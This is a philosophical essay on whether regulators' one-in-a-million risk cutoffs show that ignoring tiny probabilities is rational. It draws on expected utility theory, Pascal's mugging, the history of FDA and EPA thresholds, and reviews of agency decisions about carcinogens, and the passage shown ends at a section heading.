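# Whether Regulators' One-in-a-Million Cutoffs Show That Ignoring Tiny Probabilities Is Rational

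## The appeal to regulators' cutoffs and what it would have to show

A de minimis risk is one so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Agencies that regulate chemicals, food additives or industrial plants use the idea to decide which hazards call for action, and the figure people most often associate with it is one in a million. A de minimis cutoff is a rule that makes a decision depend on whether the probability of some outcome is below a low threshold.

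Philosophers worry about small probabilities because the standard theory of rational choice gives weight to every possible outcome, so even a very improbable one can settle a decision if it is good or bad enough. Some philosophers reply that a rational agent may, or even must, treat very small probabilities as zero. Supporters of this view could cite regulators, who are careful, spend public money under legal scrutiny, and seem to do exactly this. Whether regulators' practice supports the view depends on what they ignore and why. The answer also affects decisions outside philosophy, such as how much to spend on making human extinction slightly less likely.

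### Expected utility, fanaticism and the mugger

Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent picks the option with the highest sum of utilities weighted by their probabilities, where the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good or bad it is. If option A can lead to various outcomes o, its expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with charities. One charity saves one life for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, an expected 10 lives, so the theory favours it, and many people would agree. But a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves an expected 10 lives, as does a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. A donor who follows the theory even in the last case lets one person die for a chance that will almost certainly save no one.

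Fanaticism is the general form of this result. It says that for any probability p above zero, however small, and any finite utility u, there is some utility U such that a chance p of U is better than u for certain. The gamble has the higher expected utility whenever pU > u, that is, whenever U > u/p. Since u/p is finite, some outcome will exceed it if utilities have no upper limit. An upper limit would block this step, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the usual axioms for expected utility theory imply one. But additional happy lives would then matter less and less as their number grows, which she finds hard to accept as ethics.

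Pascal's mugging, a case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, raises the same difficulty. A stranger promises a vast reward, in Kosonen's version a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension, in return for a little money. The stranger will almost certainly not deliver the reward, yet under expected utility theory one should pay. In Martin Smith's version, from *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the stranger instead threatens to order a nuclear strike unless you hand over your wallet. Suppose the probability that he can and will do this is one in a billion, and that the war would kill five billion people. Keeping the wallet then means five expected deaths, which outweigh the value of any wallet. Even if the probability is only one in a hundred billion, higher stakes can make up for it. One reply is that a larger promise deserves less belief. If credence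 falls faster than the promised reward grows, the calculation never favours paying, and no threshold is needed. Whether credences must fall that fast is open to dispute.

Fanaticism is harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity because there is an argument for it apart from the formula. A devil offers a man with one year to live ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999. He accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and cut the chance by a tenth of a percent. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the man's chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. To stop him, one must say either that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for losing a tenth of a percent of the probability, or that a series of improvements can leave a man worse off. Both claims are awkward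 to defend, so a respectable practice of ignoring tiny probabilities would help anyone who wants to defend the first.

### The proposal to ignore small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making a choice, whatever the size of the outcome. It is older than expected utility theory. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described what is now called the St. Petersburg game. In the form it soon took, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays Paul one ducat if that is the first toss, two if it is the second, four if it is the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to Paul's expected winnings, and there are infinitely many possible lengths, so his expected winnings are infinite. Yet Bernoulli's correspondent Gabriel Cramer remarked that nobody of good sense would pay 20 ducats to play.

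Bernoulli thought the explanation lay in the probabilities. He wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls, although they can give a ...". Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* reproduces the letters in which Bernoulli tried to put a number on this. He reasoned that a man who will not pay 20 ducats to play regards a prize above 20 as impossible. He therefore dropped the prizes of 32, 64 and upwards, whose probabilities total 1/32, which left the game worth two and a half ducats. Bernoulli was not satisfied with this method. He thought the boundary of what can be neglected had "a certain latitude", and he saw no good reason to count a chance of 1/99 while dropping a chance of 1/100.

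His uncle Jacob Bernoulli had wanted officials to draw such a line. In the *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), he suggested that magistrates fix the probability that should count as certainty in court, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge could not favour one side. Preventing favouritism is a good reason to have a fixed line, but it gives almost no reason to choose one threshold over another.

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon observed that a man of 56 who believes himself healthy gives no thought to dying within the next 24 hours, though mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. He concluded that one may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. The figure usually given for his younger contemporary Condorcet is 1 in 144,768. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* objects that Buffon derives an "ought" from an "is". That men of 56 ignore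 a risk does not show that they ought to, unless people's everyday reactions to risk are always rational, and it is unclear why we should believe that. Neugebauer's own experiments illustrate the problem. His subjects offered the same price for every version of the St. Petersburg game that allowed more than six tails in a row, from which he infers that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. If people's behavior alone set the threshold, an air passenger could rationally ignore a 1 in 64 chance of a crash.

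Modern defenders of ignoring tiny probabilities disagree about whether doing so is required or only permitted. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that we should discount very small probabilities to zero, "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". The threshold usually reported for him is 1 in 2 quadrillion. Nicholas Smith, writing in 2014, defends only a permission: for any lottery in any decision, there is some positive probability below which the agent need not consider the outcomes. He argues that decision theory already requires agents to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so an agent who ignores everything within some small distance of zero has complied. But an agent may decline to use a permission, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Nicholas Smith's principle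 therefore doesn't make it irrational to pay a fortune for a ticket to the St. Petersburg game.

One in a million is about two billion times higher than Monton's threshold. If regulators' conduct were evidence for discounting at all, it would support ignoring many probabilities that he thinks we should count.

### The argument from regulators

Little of the case for ignoring tiny probabilities rests on regulation. Monton argues from the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, Nicholas Smith from the limits of precision, and Buffon and Nicolaus Bernoulli from the habits of sensible private people. Martin Smith comes closest to appealing to regulators. He says that the term "de minimis" is "taken from a well-known practice in risk management", but a few lines later he calls that practice "controversial", and he doesn't use it as evidence for his view. His own argument, which leads him to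 a new decision theory built on a non-probabilistic notion of risk, begins with a cook who drives to the shops for a missing ingredient and does not seriously consider that he might kill someone on the way. People seem to assume the inference from what agencies do to what is rational more often than they argue for it.

It still deserves a proper statement, because it would improve on Buffon's. The man of 56 does not decide to ignore his death tomorrow; it just doesn't cross his mind. An agency that adopts a cutoff has to write it down, give reasons and answer objections from industry, from campaigners and sometimes from a court. In its strong form the argument runs:

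1. Regulators set aside outcomes whose probability is below a cutoff near one in a million, however bad those outcomes would be.
2. They do so because they judge that such probabilities deserve no weight.
3. When careful people deliberate in public for decades, the principles they settle on are good evidence of what rationality requires.
4. Therefore rationality requires an agent to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, however much is at stake.

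A weaker form asks less of the experts:

1. Regulators set aside outcomes below such a cutoff, however bad, and judge that they are right to do so.
2. A policy that careful people defend in public for decades is not absurd.
3. Therefore it is not absurd to ignore tiny probabilities, however much is at stake.

The strong form would support Monton. A critic can object again that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is", and the answer would have to be that regulators' practice is only evidence here, as doctors' agreement is evidence about a treatment. But doctors' agreement counts because they have seen what happens to patients. Regulators know a lot about toxicology and engineering, but it is less clear what experience would have taught them how to weigh a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The weak form avoids most of this problem. It would give some support to Nicholas Smith's view that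 discounting is permissible, and it would answer anyone who thinks discounting too silly to discuss, but it wouldn't help with the devil's 50,000 bargains.

Either way, the argument needs its description of the practice to be true, and four things could make it false or useless.

### What the practice would have to be like

For the cutoffs to show that ignoring tiny probabilities is rational, regulators would have to be ignoring improbable outcomes, not just an improbable harm to each of many people. Individual risk is the probability that a given source kills a given exposed person or makes them ill. Expected deaths are the probability-weighted average number of deaths; if everyone is equally exposed, this equals the individual risk of death times the number of people exposed. If a food additive gives each of 10 million consumers, independently, a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer,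 the expected deaths are 10, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. An agency that approves the additive because the individual risk is low is accepting about ten deaths that it should expect. If instead a single accident at a plant, with a probability of one in a million, would kill all 10 million people living around it, the individual risk and the expected deaths are the same, but almost certainly nobody dies. Only the plant case resembles Pascal's mugging, so a cutoff for additives is no precedent for ignoring risks of that kind.

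The additive case also differs from ignoring a tiny probability because the one in a million is an incremental probability, the amount the additive adds to a consumer's already substantial chance of dying of cancer. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability and argues that nearly every case of practical interest involves the latter. A single vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already middling chance of winning. If a person's risk of cancer goes from 20% to 20.0001%, a rule for treating tiny probabilities as zero doesn't apply, since neither figure is tiny.

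The cutoff must also be stakes-independent, meaning that it stays the same however bad the outcome is. The dispute with expected utility theory is over this requirement. Suppose an agency ignores a probability p of N deaths only if p is below k/N, for some constant k, so that the threshold falls as the accident gets bigger. This condition is equivalent to pN < k, so the agency is ignoring small numbers of expected deaths. That is sensible, but it offers no protection against a mugger, who only has to raise N. Nicholas Smith's principle has the same gap, since it lets the threshold differ from one lottery to the next and, as stated, doesn't prevent it from shrinking as the prize grows. It would be startling to find a fixed cutoff in a rulebook, because a cutoff of one in a million would require an agency to ignore a chance of just under one in a million that all eight billion people alive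 would be killed, or about 8,000 expected deaths.

The argument also depends on why agencies have cutoffs. A defender of expected utility theory can endorse a cutoff that saves decision costs, which are the time, money and effort that making a decision takes, when working out a risk would take more of these than the answer could be worth. Martin Smith describes and rejects the view that ignoring small risks helps only agents of limited powers and that an ideal reasoner would give it up. The philosopher Matthew Adler has defended this view, and if regulators adopted their cutoffs to save decision costs, their practice would support him. The argument needs regulators to hold that small probabilities would deserve no weight even if weighing them took no time, money or effort. The weak form needs this as much as the strong one does, because ignoring small probabilities may be absurd as a principle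 even if it is not absurd as a shortcut.

Finally, the rule has to be consistent. Buffon's man ignores a chance of dying of about 1 in 10,000 each day. At constant odds, his chance of dying within the year is about 3.5%, which he would be foolish to ignore. A requirement of rationality should not count the same danger as zero or as 3.5% depending on whether one considers it by the day or by the year. It also makes no sense to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events because each falls below the cutoff. A defender of discounting therefore has to say what counts as one outcome and use that definition across decisions. An agency can accept some inconsistency here, and the weak form of the argument is compatible with a little as well. The strong form is not, because it treats the agency's rule as a guide to what rationality demands.

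Even a practice that met all these conditions would only support ignoring small chances of harm, and fanaticism also concerns small chances of gain. Tarsney defines a fanatic about gains as someone who gives up a certain good for a minute chance of an astronomical one, and a fanatic about harms as someone who accepts a certain bad outcome to avoid a minute chance of an astronomically worse one. An agency that declines to ban a product over a remote danger resembles the pedestrian who keeps his wallet when the stranger threatens war, but not the one who keeps it when the stranger promises the Seventh Dimension. One could argue that people generally take harms more seriously than missed benefits, so anyone who may ignore a remote disaster may also ignore a remote windfall. That is plausible, but it requires an extra premise about how harms and benefits compare, which regulators did not supply.

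The kind of probability may also differ. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a policy of ignoring low objective chances from one of ignoring low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. A regulator's one in a million usually comes from a calculation, however rough, based on doses, exposures or failure rates. The one in a billion that Martin Smith gives his mugger expresses disbelief as a number. Someone might reasonably trust the regulator's number and distrust Smith's, or think that only poorly grounded numbers like Smith's should be rounded down, in which case agencies' practice would be a precedent for ignoring the wrong kind of probability.

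## What the written cutoffs instruct regulators to do

In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007) sorts the cutoffs in American risk regulation. He counts any low threshold of probability as a de minimis test if it makes some difference to an official's choice. The threshold can apply to any state of affairs, such as a particular person dying of cancer, a river rising above a certain height, or a certain model of how a poison works being true. The threshold need not be a number. For example, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses an additive that does not cause cancer, it takes the highest dose at which animals showed no ill effect and typically divides it by 100. Harm is then very unlikely, but nobody has calculated the probability.

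Two of Adler's distinctions matter for interpreting the numerical rules. The first separates incremental probabilities from simple ones, which are the chance of the outcome itself. The second separates probabilities over a stated period, such as a year, from those over a whole lifetime. A steady risk is about 70 times smaller per year than per lifetime, so readers need to know the period to interpret "one in a million."

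### Three uses of a cutoff

Agencies use cutoffs in at least three ways. In the simplest, an official permits a source of risk if the probability of harm is below the cutoff and bans it otherwise. In the second, she also permits the source if the probability is below the cutoff, but otherwise analyzes costs, benefits or available technology more fully before deciding. In the third, she uses the cutoff to determine which outcomes she may leave out of an analysis already under way.

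Only a cutoff of this last kind has the form of probability discounting. Adler's notation, slightly simplified, makes this clear. Let A be a policy, O some outcome and p the probability of O if the agency adopts A. The expected value of A is then

V(A) = p · V(A, O) + (1 − p) · V(A, not O)

where V(A, O) is the expected value of the policy if O happens and V(A, not O) its expected value if O does not. Discounting replaces the whole sum with V(A, not O) whenever p is below the threshold. The size of V(A, O) then makes no difference, and this is how discounting stops the mugger.

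Under a rule for permitting or banning a source, the official compares one probability with a cutoff. She doesn't add up possible outcomes, so there is no improbable one to leave out of the sum. The difference from discounting small probabilities is even clearer above the cutoff, where she bans the source whatever its benefits, while someone who discounts would weigh the harm against the benefit.

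The screening rule is harder to tell apart from discounting. If a source can cause only one kind of harm, both let it through below the line and weigh the harm above it. They differ when a source can cause more than one kind. Suppose a chemical plant's routine emissions put a neighbour's cancer risk above the line, and the plant also has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding. The emissions trigger a full analysis, and the screening rule allows the analyst to include the explosion, weighted by its small probability, whereas a discounter would leave it out. Applying the screening rule also doesn't commit an official to any view about what a full analysis would have found for the sources it lets through. She can believe that every probability counts but that small ones are seldom worth the effort of working out.

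### Outcomes left out of the calculation

Flood and earthquake standards are the clearest examples of the third use. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold the 100-year flood, which a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. The engineers aim to make it virtually certain that the town stays dry in any flood up to that level, and they disregard larger ones. People who write building codes do the same with earthquakes. Adler describes the 475-year earthquake as a fairly standard cutoff. A building should not collapse in any earthquake up to that size, and the designer ignores larger ones.

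This is discounting in form, but the probabilities are not tiny. Over 30 years a river has about a 26% chance of exceeding its 100-year level at least once, and over 50 years the chance of an earthquake beyond the 475-year size is about 10%. Suppose a flood above the levee would do a billion dollars of damage. At 1% a year the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the design rule counts it as zero. Engineers need some largest flood to design for, because no levee can hold every flood, and a cutoff supplies one. That better explains the rule than the idea that a 1% chance deserves no weight. Engineers also use a stricter cutoff where more people are at risk. For levees that protect cities, they typically design for the "standard project flood", which Adler puts at something like the 500-year flood.

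A rule on nuclear waste comes closer to what the philosophers have in mind. The American government planned to bury spent fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the Department of Energy has to show by calculation that a repository there would keep radiation doses within set limits. Under an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, in the section of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?*, the department's assessments "shall not include" events that have less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. The rule was still in force in August 2026 and contains no exception for events with especially bad consequences. On its face, the cutoff applies regardless of the stakes, and it removes improbable outcomes from a calculation rather than sorting sources of risk.

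The cutoffs for nuclear waste repositories are the best evidence in the rulebooks that regulators discount tiny probabilities. They also differ from each other in the same way as Monton, who requires discounting, and Nicholas Smith, who permits it. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy must leave out events below the cutoff. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, the Code of Federal Regulations provides only that assessments "need not consider" events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. Both cutoffs come to about one in 100 million per year.

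Still, the Yucca Mountain rule does not set out a general principle about small probabilities, because the cutoff depends on which standard the department is assessing. An older text of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's matching rule, *Limits on performance assessments*, also required the department to leave out events with up to one chance in 10 over 10,000 years, but only when it checked the standards for groundwater and for people who drill into the site by accident. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance over that period therefore counted for some standards but not for others. A view about which probabilities deserve weight could not explain this difference, since the event's probability is the same in each assessment.

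The EPA rule also allows the department to skip more probable events if including them would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. That exemption does depend on consequences. The probability cutoff still applies after that period, for as long as the geology remains stable. If it stays stable for a million years, an event just under the annual cutoff has about a 1% chance of happening in that time.

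More important for the mugger, the subject limits how bad the outcome can be. The assessments concern radiation that escapes from one repository in a desert. EPA could set a cutoff without asking what it would do if the outcome were a million times worse, because nobody can make an event at Yucca Mountain a million times worse just by saying so. Accepting the rule for buried fuel does not commit an official to ignoring a one-in-100-million chance that everyone dies.

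Adler suggests one further case. An analyst who wants to allow for scientific uncertainty can assign a probability to each possible model of how a dose produces disease. There are infinitely many such models, so in practice she considers a few and drops the rest, which Adler explains by the limits of what an analyst can think through. The small probabilities here are degrees of belief, like the one in a billion that Martin Smith gives his mugger. But this approach is mostly used by scholars, and according to Adler, the leading American health and safety agencies have generally resisted assigning probabilities to models at all.

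### What one in a million measures

None of these cutoffs is one in a million. Regulators use that figure mainly for substances that cause cancer, to permit or screen sources. Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as Adler described it in 2007, EPA had to consider stricter emission standards for an industry if a pollutant added more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. At abandoned waste sites, EPA would not require a clean-up if the added lifetime risk was below one in a million for someone with the "reasonable maximum exposure". FDA used the same number for certain food additives, based on a consumer at the 90th percentile of intake.

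Each cutoff applies to the added risk that one source poses to one highly exposed person over a lifetime. Each of these qualifications makes the cutoffs a poorer precedent for ignoring improbable outcomes.

A source at the cutoff adds slightly to a cancer risk that is already large. Kelly's *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) puts the lifetime chance of developing cancer from all causes at about 1 in 3. Tarsney's single vote likewise makes a small difference to a probability that is not small.

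Adler mentions another reading of the figure that would better suit a defender of discounting. On this reading, it is the simple probability that this particular dump causes John Smith's death, which really is about one in a million, rather than the increase in his chance of dying. Risk assessors use this reading less often, though Adler thinks it may fit some moral theories. But it is a poor basis for ignoring the risk. The outcome for Smith is the same whichever source kills him, and if the cause counts as part of the outcome, a dump's owner could get below the cutoff by counting each drum of waste as a separate source.

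The agency assesses the risk to a hypothetical person defined by her exposure. She may live at the factory fence, or eat more of the additive than nine in ten consumers. The agency estimates her risk from the high end of what the data allow. Kelly stresses that one in a million is an upper bound, so the true risk may be much lower. An agency that disregards such a risk may believe that most people's risk is even smaller. It may also not have considered how many people are exposed, since the test doesn't include that number.

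The harm in the cancer rules is also always the same, one person's cancer. This matters more for the dispute about fanaticism than the units do. Because the outcome never gets worse, the rules don't show whether the cutoff is independent of the stakes. An agency that uses a fixed threshold for one person's cancer might not keep it for a million deaths at once.

### Comparing the figures

If probabilities stopped deserving weight below one in a million, other agencies should set their cutoffs near that level. The cutoffs must cover the same period to be compared. A one-in-a-million risk spread evenly over 70 years is about 1.4 in 100 million a year.

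The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated workplace carcinogens by a much looser standard. By Adler's account, it would leave a substance alone if the added lifetime cancer risk to someone exposed throughout her working life was substantially below 1 in 1,000. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, adopted the goal that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reproduces this goal, and Adler translates the limit into an annual risk of 1 in 2 million.

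| Cutoff | Probability of what | As written | Per year, roughly | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug residues in food | A consumer's added lifetime cancer risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 70 million | Whether to approve the drug |
| OSHA, carcinogens at work | A worker's added lifetime cancer risk | Substantially below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 70,000 | Whether to regulate |
| NRC safety goal | Prompt death of an average neighbour in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | 1 in 2 million | Whether regulations are adequate |
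| EPA, Yucca Mountain | An event that could affect the repository | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 100 million | What enters the assessment |
| Building codes | An earthquake above the design size | 475-year earthquake | 1 in 475 | What the designer allows for |
| Levees | A flood above the design level | 100-year flood | 1 in 100 | What the designer allows for |

Some of this spread arises because the figures measure different things. The NRC's figure covers an average neighbour's risk of immediate death, while FDA's covers a cancer that may take decades to develop, and the flood and earthquake figures cover events that may kill nobody. But OSHA's threshold and FDA's both concern one person's added lifetime risk of cancer, and they differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Kelly reports an even wider gap within EPA, whose target risks for arsenic differed by a factor of a million from one regulation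 to another.

The NRC's goal is also hard to read as a statement about negligible probabilities because it depends on how dangerous the rest of life is. The figure of 1 in 2 million is 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, which is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If safer cars and houses halved that risk, the goal would tighten to 1 in 4 million, even though a probability of 1 in 2 million would be just as small as before. The commissioners added that a plant which exceeded the 0.1% would not necessarily impose a significant additional risk. They also proposed that the frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million per year of reactor operation. This figure applies to an accident rather than to one person's cancer, but it is a target, and engineers have to estimate the probability of a large release, rather than ignore it, to show that a reactor meets the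 target.

A defender of discounting can reply that there may be a single threshold below which probabilities deserve no weight, and that the agencies set all their cutoffs above it for reasons of cost or politics. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would be compatible with every row of the table. But in that case the cutoffs show only that officials tolerate different risks in different places, and they are no evidence of where the threshold is or whether there is one.

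Some of these figures are more current than others. The FDA's figure and the EPA's figure for Yucca Mountain were in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, while those for OSHA, building codes and levees are the ones Adler gave in 2007. The rules for reactors are changing. In 2026 the NRC issued new licensing rules, known as Part 53, and the American Nuclear Society's report *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* notes that the commission changed a proposal about health objectives before finalizing the rules. *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), by K&L Gates, explains that applicants under the new rules propose their own risk measures and targets. The NRC has since asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes approaches its staff would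 accept.

### Where the number came from

The history of the one-in-a-million cutoff begins with a cranberry scare in 1959. Shortly before Thanksgiving, inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing herbicide in the American crop, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any, which nearly ruined growers. The Secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help determine which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. The institute's director asked the biostatistician Nathan Mantel how many laboratory animals it takes to establish that a substance is safe.

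In 1961 Mantel and his colleague Ray Bryan pointed out that answering this required first defining "safe". For the purposes of discussion, they took it to mean a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer, though the definition was not the subject of their article. Kelly reports that when someone asked Mantel how he had chosen the figure, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

FDA needed a cutoff for a different reason. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, farmers could give a carcinogenic drug to animals only if no residue of it remained in the food. But a test can show only that any residue is below the level it can detect, and a more sensitive test may later find some. The immediate problem was diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that made cattle grow faster. In 1973 FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's risk level of 1 in 100 million to set how sensitive the tests had to be. In the final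 rule of 1977, it raised the level a hundredfold to 1 in a million, which it described as the "maximum lifetime risk that is essentially zero".

The present version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), works in the same way. FDA calculates the concentration in the diet at which test animals would have a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million, and assumes that this concentration does not significantly increase people's risk. It then works out the matching concentration in meat, milk or eggs. The company must supply a test that can detect residues at that level, and if the test detects none, FDA treats the food as containing "no residue".

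Defenders of probability discounting can fairly cite FDA's phrase "essentially zero," which resembles discounting more than any other phrase in this history. FDA did treat a positive risk as though it were zero. But its statute allowed no residue at all, and FDA had to interpret that in a way a chemist could apply. An agency free to weigh a tiny cancer risk against cheaper beef would not have needed to call the risk zero. The choice of threshold also drew little public debate. Kelly counts only two comments on it, although FDA's commissioner had specifically asked for them.

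The one-in-a-million figure spread from animal drugs to pesticides, waste sites and incinerators, and its meaning changed along the way. FDA had stated that its "essentially zero" did not define an acceptable level of residues. Kelly compares it to a speed of one mile an hour, which a policeman might count as standing still but nobody would propose as a motorway speed limit. Many later officials treated one in a million as the limit. EPA tried to correct this in its 1990 rules for waste sites by making one in a million only a "point of departure" and describing risks of up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable.

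In 1991 Kelly looked for the justification for the one-in-a-million figure. She searched databases and telephoned the White House, EPA, FDA, two former heads of EPA, Greenpeace and many others. None of the officials at agencies that used the number knew what it was based on. One said it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase". She concluded that the number was arbitrary and had no sound scientific, social or economic basis as a goal for cleaning up waste.

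Kelly's paper needs to be read with some care, because she worked for a toxicology firm and was arguing that clean-ups to one in a million waste billions of dollars. Her informal telephone survey can show that officials had forgotten a reason for the figure, but not that there never was one. Mantel's remark about the hat is better evidence, though it concerns the original figure of 1 in 100 million, not the one FDA adopted. An arbitrary line may also work well for some purposes. Chemists, like Jacob Bernoulli's magistrates, need a fixed line more than they need any particular one. But officials who could not say why they used one in a million could not vouch for it as the point at which a probability stops mattering.

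## How decisions vary with the number of people exposed and the number of exposures

Most of the cancer rules leave out the number of people exposed, so an official who applied one strictly would treat a hazard to one village the same as a hazard to a whole country. But agencies often have some discretion, and how they used it is better evidence than the written cutoffs of which risks they thought worth ignoring.

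### What American agencies did about carcinogens

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens, using the Federal Register and supporting documents. Before each decision, the agency had estimated at least one of three quantities: the lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, or the expected cancer deaths per year. The reviewers looked for levels of risk above which agencies always acted and levels below which they never did.

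Agencies regulated every chemical that gave the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above 4 in 1,000, regardless of how many deaths they expected. Below that level, their decisions varied with the number of expected deaths.

| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Few expected deaths | Exposure of the whole US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
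| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Agencies applied the one-in-a-million cutoff, below which they did not act, only to hazards that reached the whole country. Where they expected few deaths, they left alone risks up to a hundred times higher.

Neither a fixed cutoff nor a rule of ignoring some fixed number of expected deaths can produce this pattern. Under the second rule, a population ten times larger would have a cutoff ten times lower. The exposed populations in the review ranged from 9,700 to 230 million, a factor of about 24,000, but the limit of inaction fell by a factor of only 100. If everyone ran the same risk, 1 in 10,000 would mean about one cancer among 9,700 people over their lifetimes, and one in a million would mean 230 among 230 million. Agencies therefore gave some weight to the number of people exposed, but less than they would have if they had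 only counted expected deaths. They may have been stricter where a risk fell heavily on a few people because that seemed unfair, a reason unrelated to small probabilities.

Travis and colleagues compared the costs of regulating 23 chemicals and found that, between the two levels, agencies acted when saving a life cost less than about $2 million and held back when it cost more. They warn that the data are limited. Still, an agency calculates the cost per life saved by dividing the cost of a rule by the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent, and a one-in-a-million risk to each of many people counts in full in that calculation.

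The agencies' own explanations support this. When EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make phosphorus, it admitted that the most exposed neighbours faced a considerable danger. EPA said that if their risk had been the only criterion, "this relatively high risk might well have led to a decision to regulate". It declined because so few people were at risk that it expected few deaths in the whole population, and because of cost. All but two of the decisions in the region of inaction rested on few expected deaths. The exceptions were arsenic from zinc smelters and benzene from storage tanks, where industry already had the best available controls and further regulation could have closed plants.

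The pattern was also new. Before 1980, according to the review, agencies generally agreed on a cutoff of one in a million whatever the size of the population, and every decision in the region of inaction came after 1983. Agencies had meanwhile gained practice with numerical estimates, using them for eight chemicals between 1976 and 1980 and for 53 in the next five years. If experts' considered judgment is evidence about rationality, it matters that they moved away from a fixed cutoff as they gained experience. But politics could also explain the change. Most of the decisions date from the Reagan administration, which wanted fewer regulations and so had reason to like a higher cutoff for small populations.

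In the 58 cases with estimates of both individual risk and population size, the reviewers saw no strong correlation between the number of people exposed and the likelihood of regulation. This seems to contradict the other findings. A probable explanation is that population size is a poor guide to expected deaths, since a pollutant may reach 230 million people but expose almost all of them to far less than the most exposed person receives. Agencies could therefore have responded to expected deaths without responding to the number of people exposed.

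The review has other limits. It includes only hazards for which an agency had estimated a risk, so it omits any dangers that officials dismissed as too improbable to estimate, and discounting would be easiest to find in those cases. The reviewers drew the boundaries to fit decisions that agencies had already made, and a few unusual cases could have moved them. In almost a third of the estimates of expected deaths, the agency had multiplied the highest individual risk by the population, which exaggerates the total and builds in a connection between the two measures. Most important, every decision concerned cancers that would strike people separately. The review therefore doesn't show what agencies would do about one improbable event that would kill thousands together, a kind of event for which some governments set stricter limits.

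In *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, Sadowitz and Graham (1995) compared the risks that American statutes and regulations permit, and found much less consistency than Travis and colleagues had reported earlier. Levels from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million mattered in one programme or another, and officials used words like "negligible" without agreeing on a number. Travis and colleagues, however, had judged consistency against a cutoff that varied with expected deaths, whereas the later survey mostly compares levels of individual risk. Sadowitz and Graham think a uniform number would make sense only if individual risk were all that mattered, and they list the number of people exposed among the factors that agencies weigh case by case. They also point out that the FDA had used one in a million to protect 200 million people who eat meat, while several EPA offices applied it to a single hypothetical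 person with the greatest possible exposure. At that cutoff, the FDA could be accepting up to 200 cancers over the meat eaters' lifetimes, while the EPA would be accepting almost none.

The same survey reports a Supreme Court remark that sounds more like discounting, though someone who thinks that every expected death counts could also agree with it. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might consider a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 significant, but that a risk of 1 in a billion could not be significant. If all 230 million Americans then alive had run a risk of 1 in a billion, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been 0.23. Stevens gave no figure between these two risks, which left the agency free to consider how many workers were exposed.

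Newer evidence of this kind is scarce. Adler observed in 2007 that scholarly interest in de minimis levels had died down since the 1980s.

### A thousand people and 230 million

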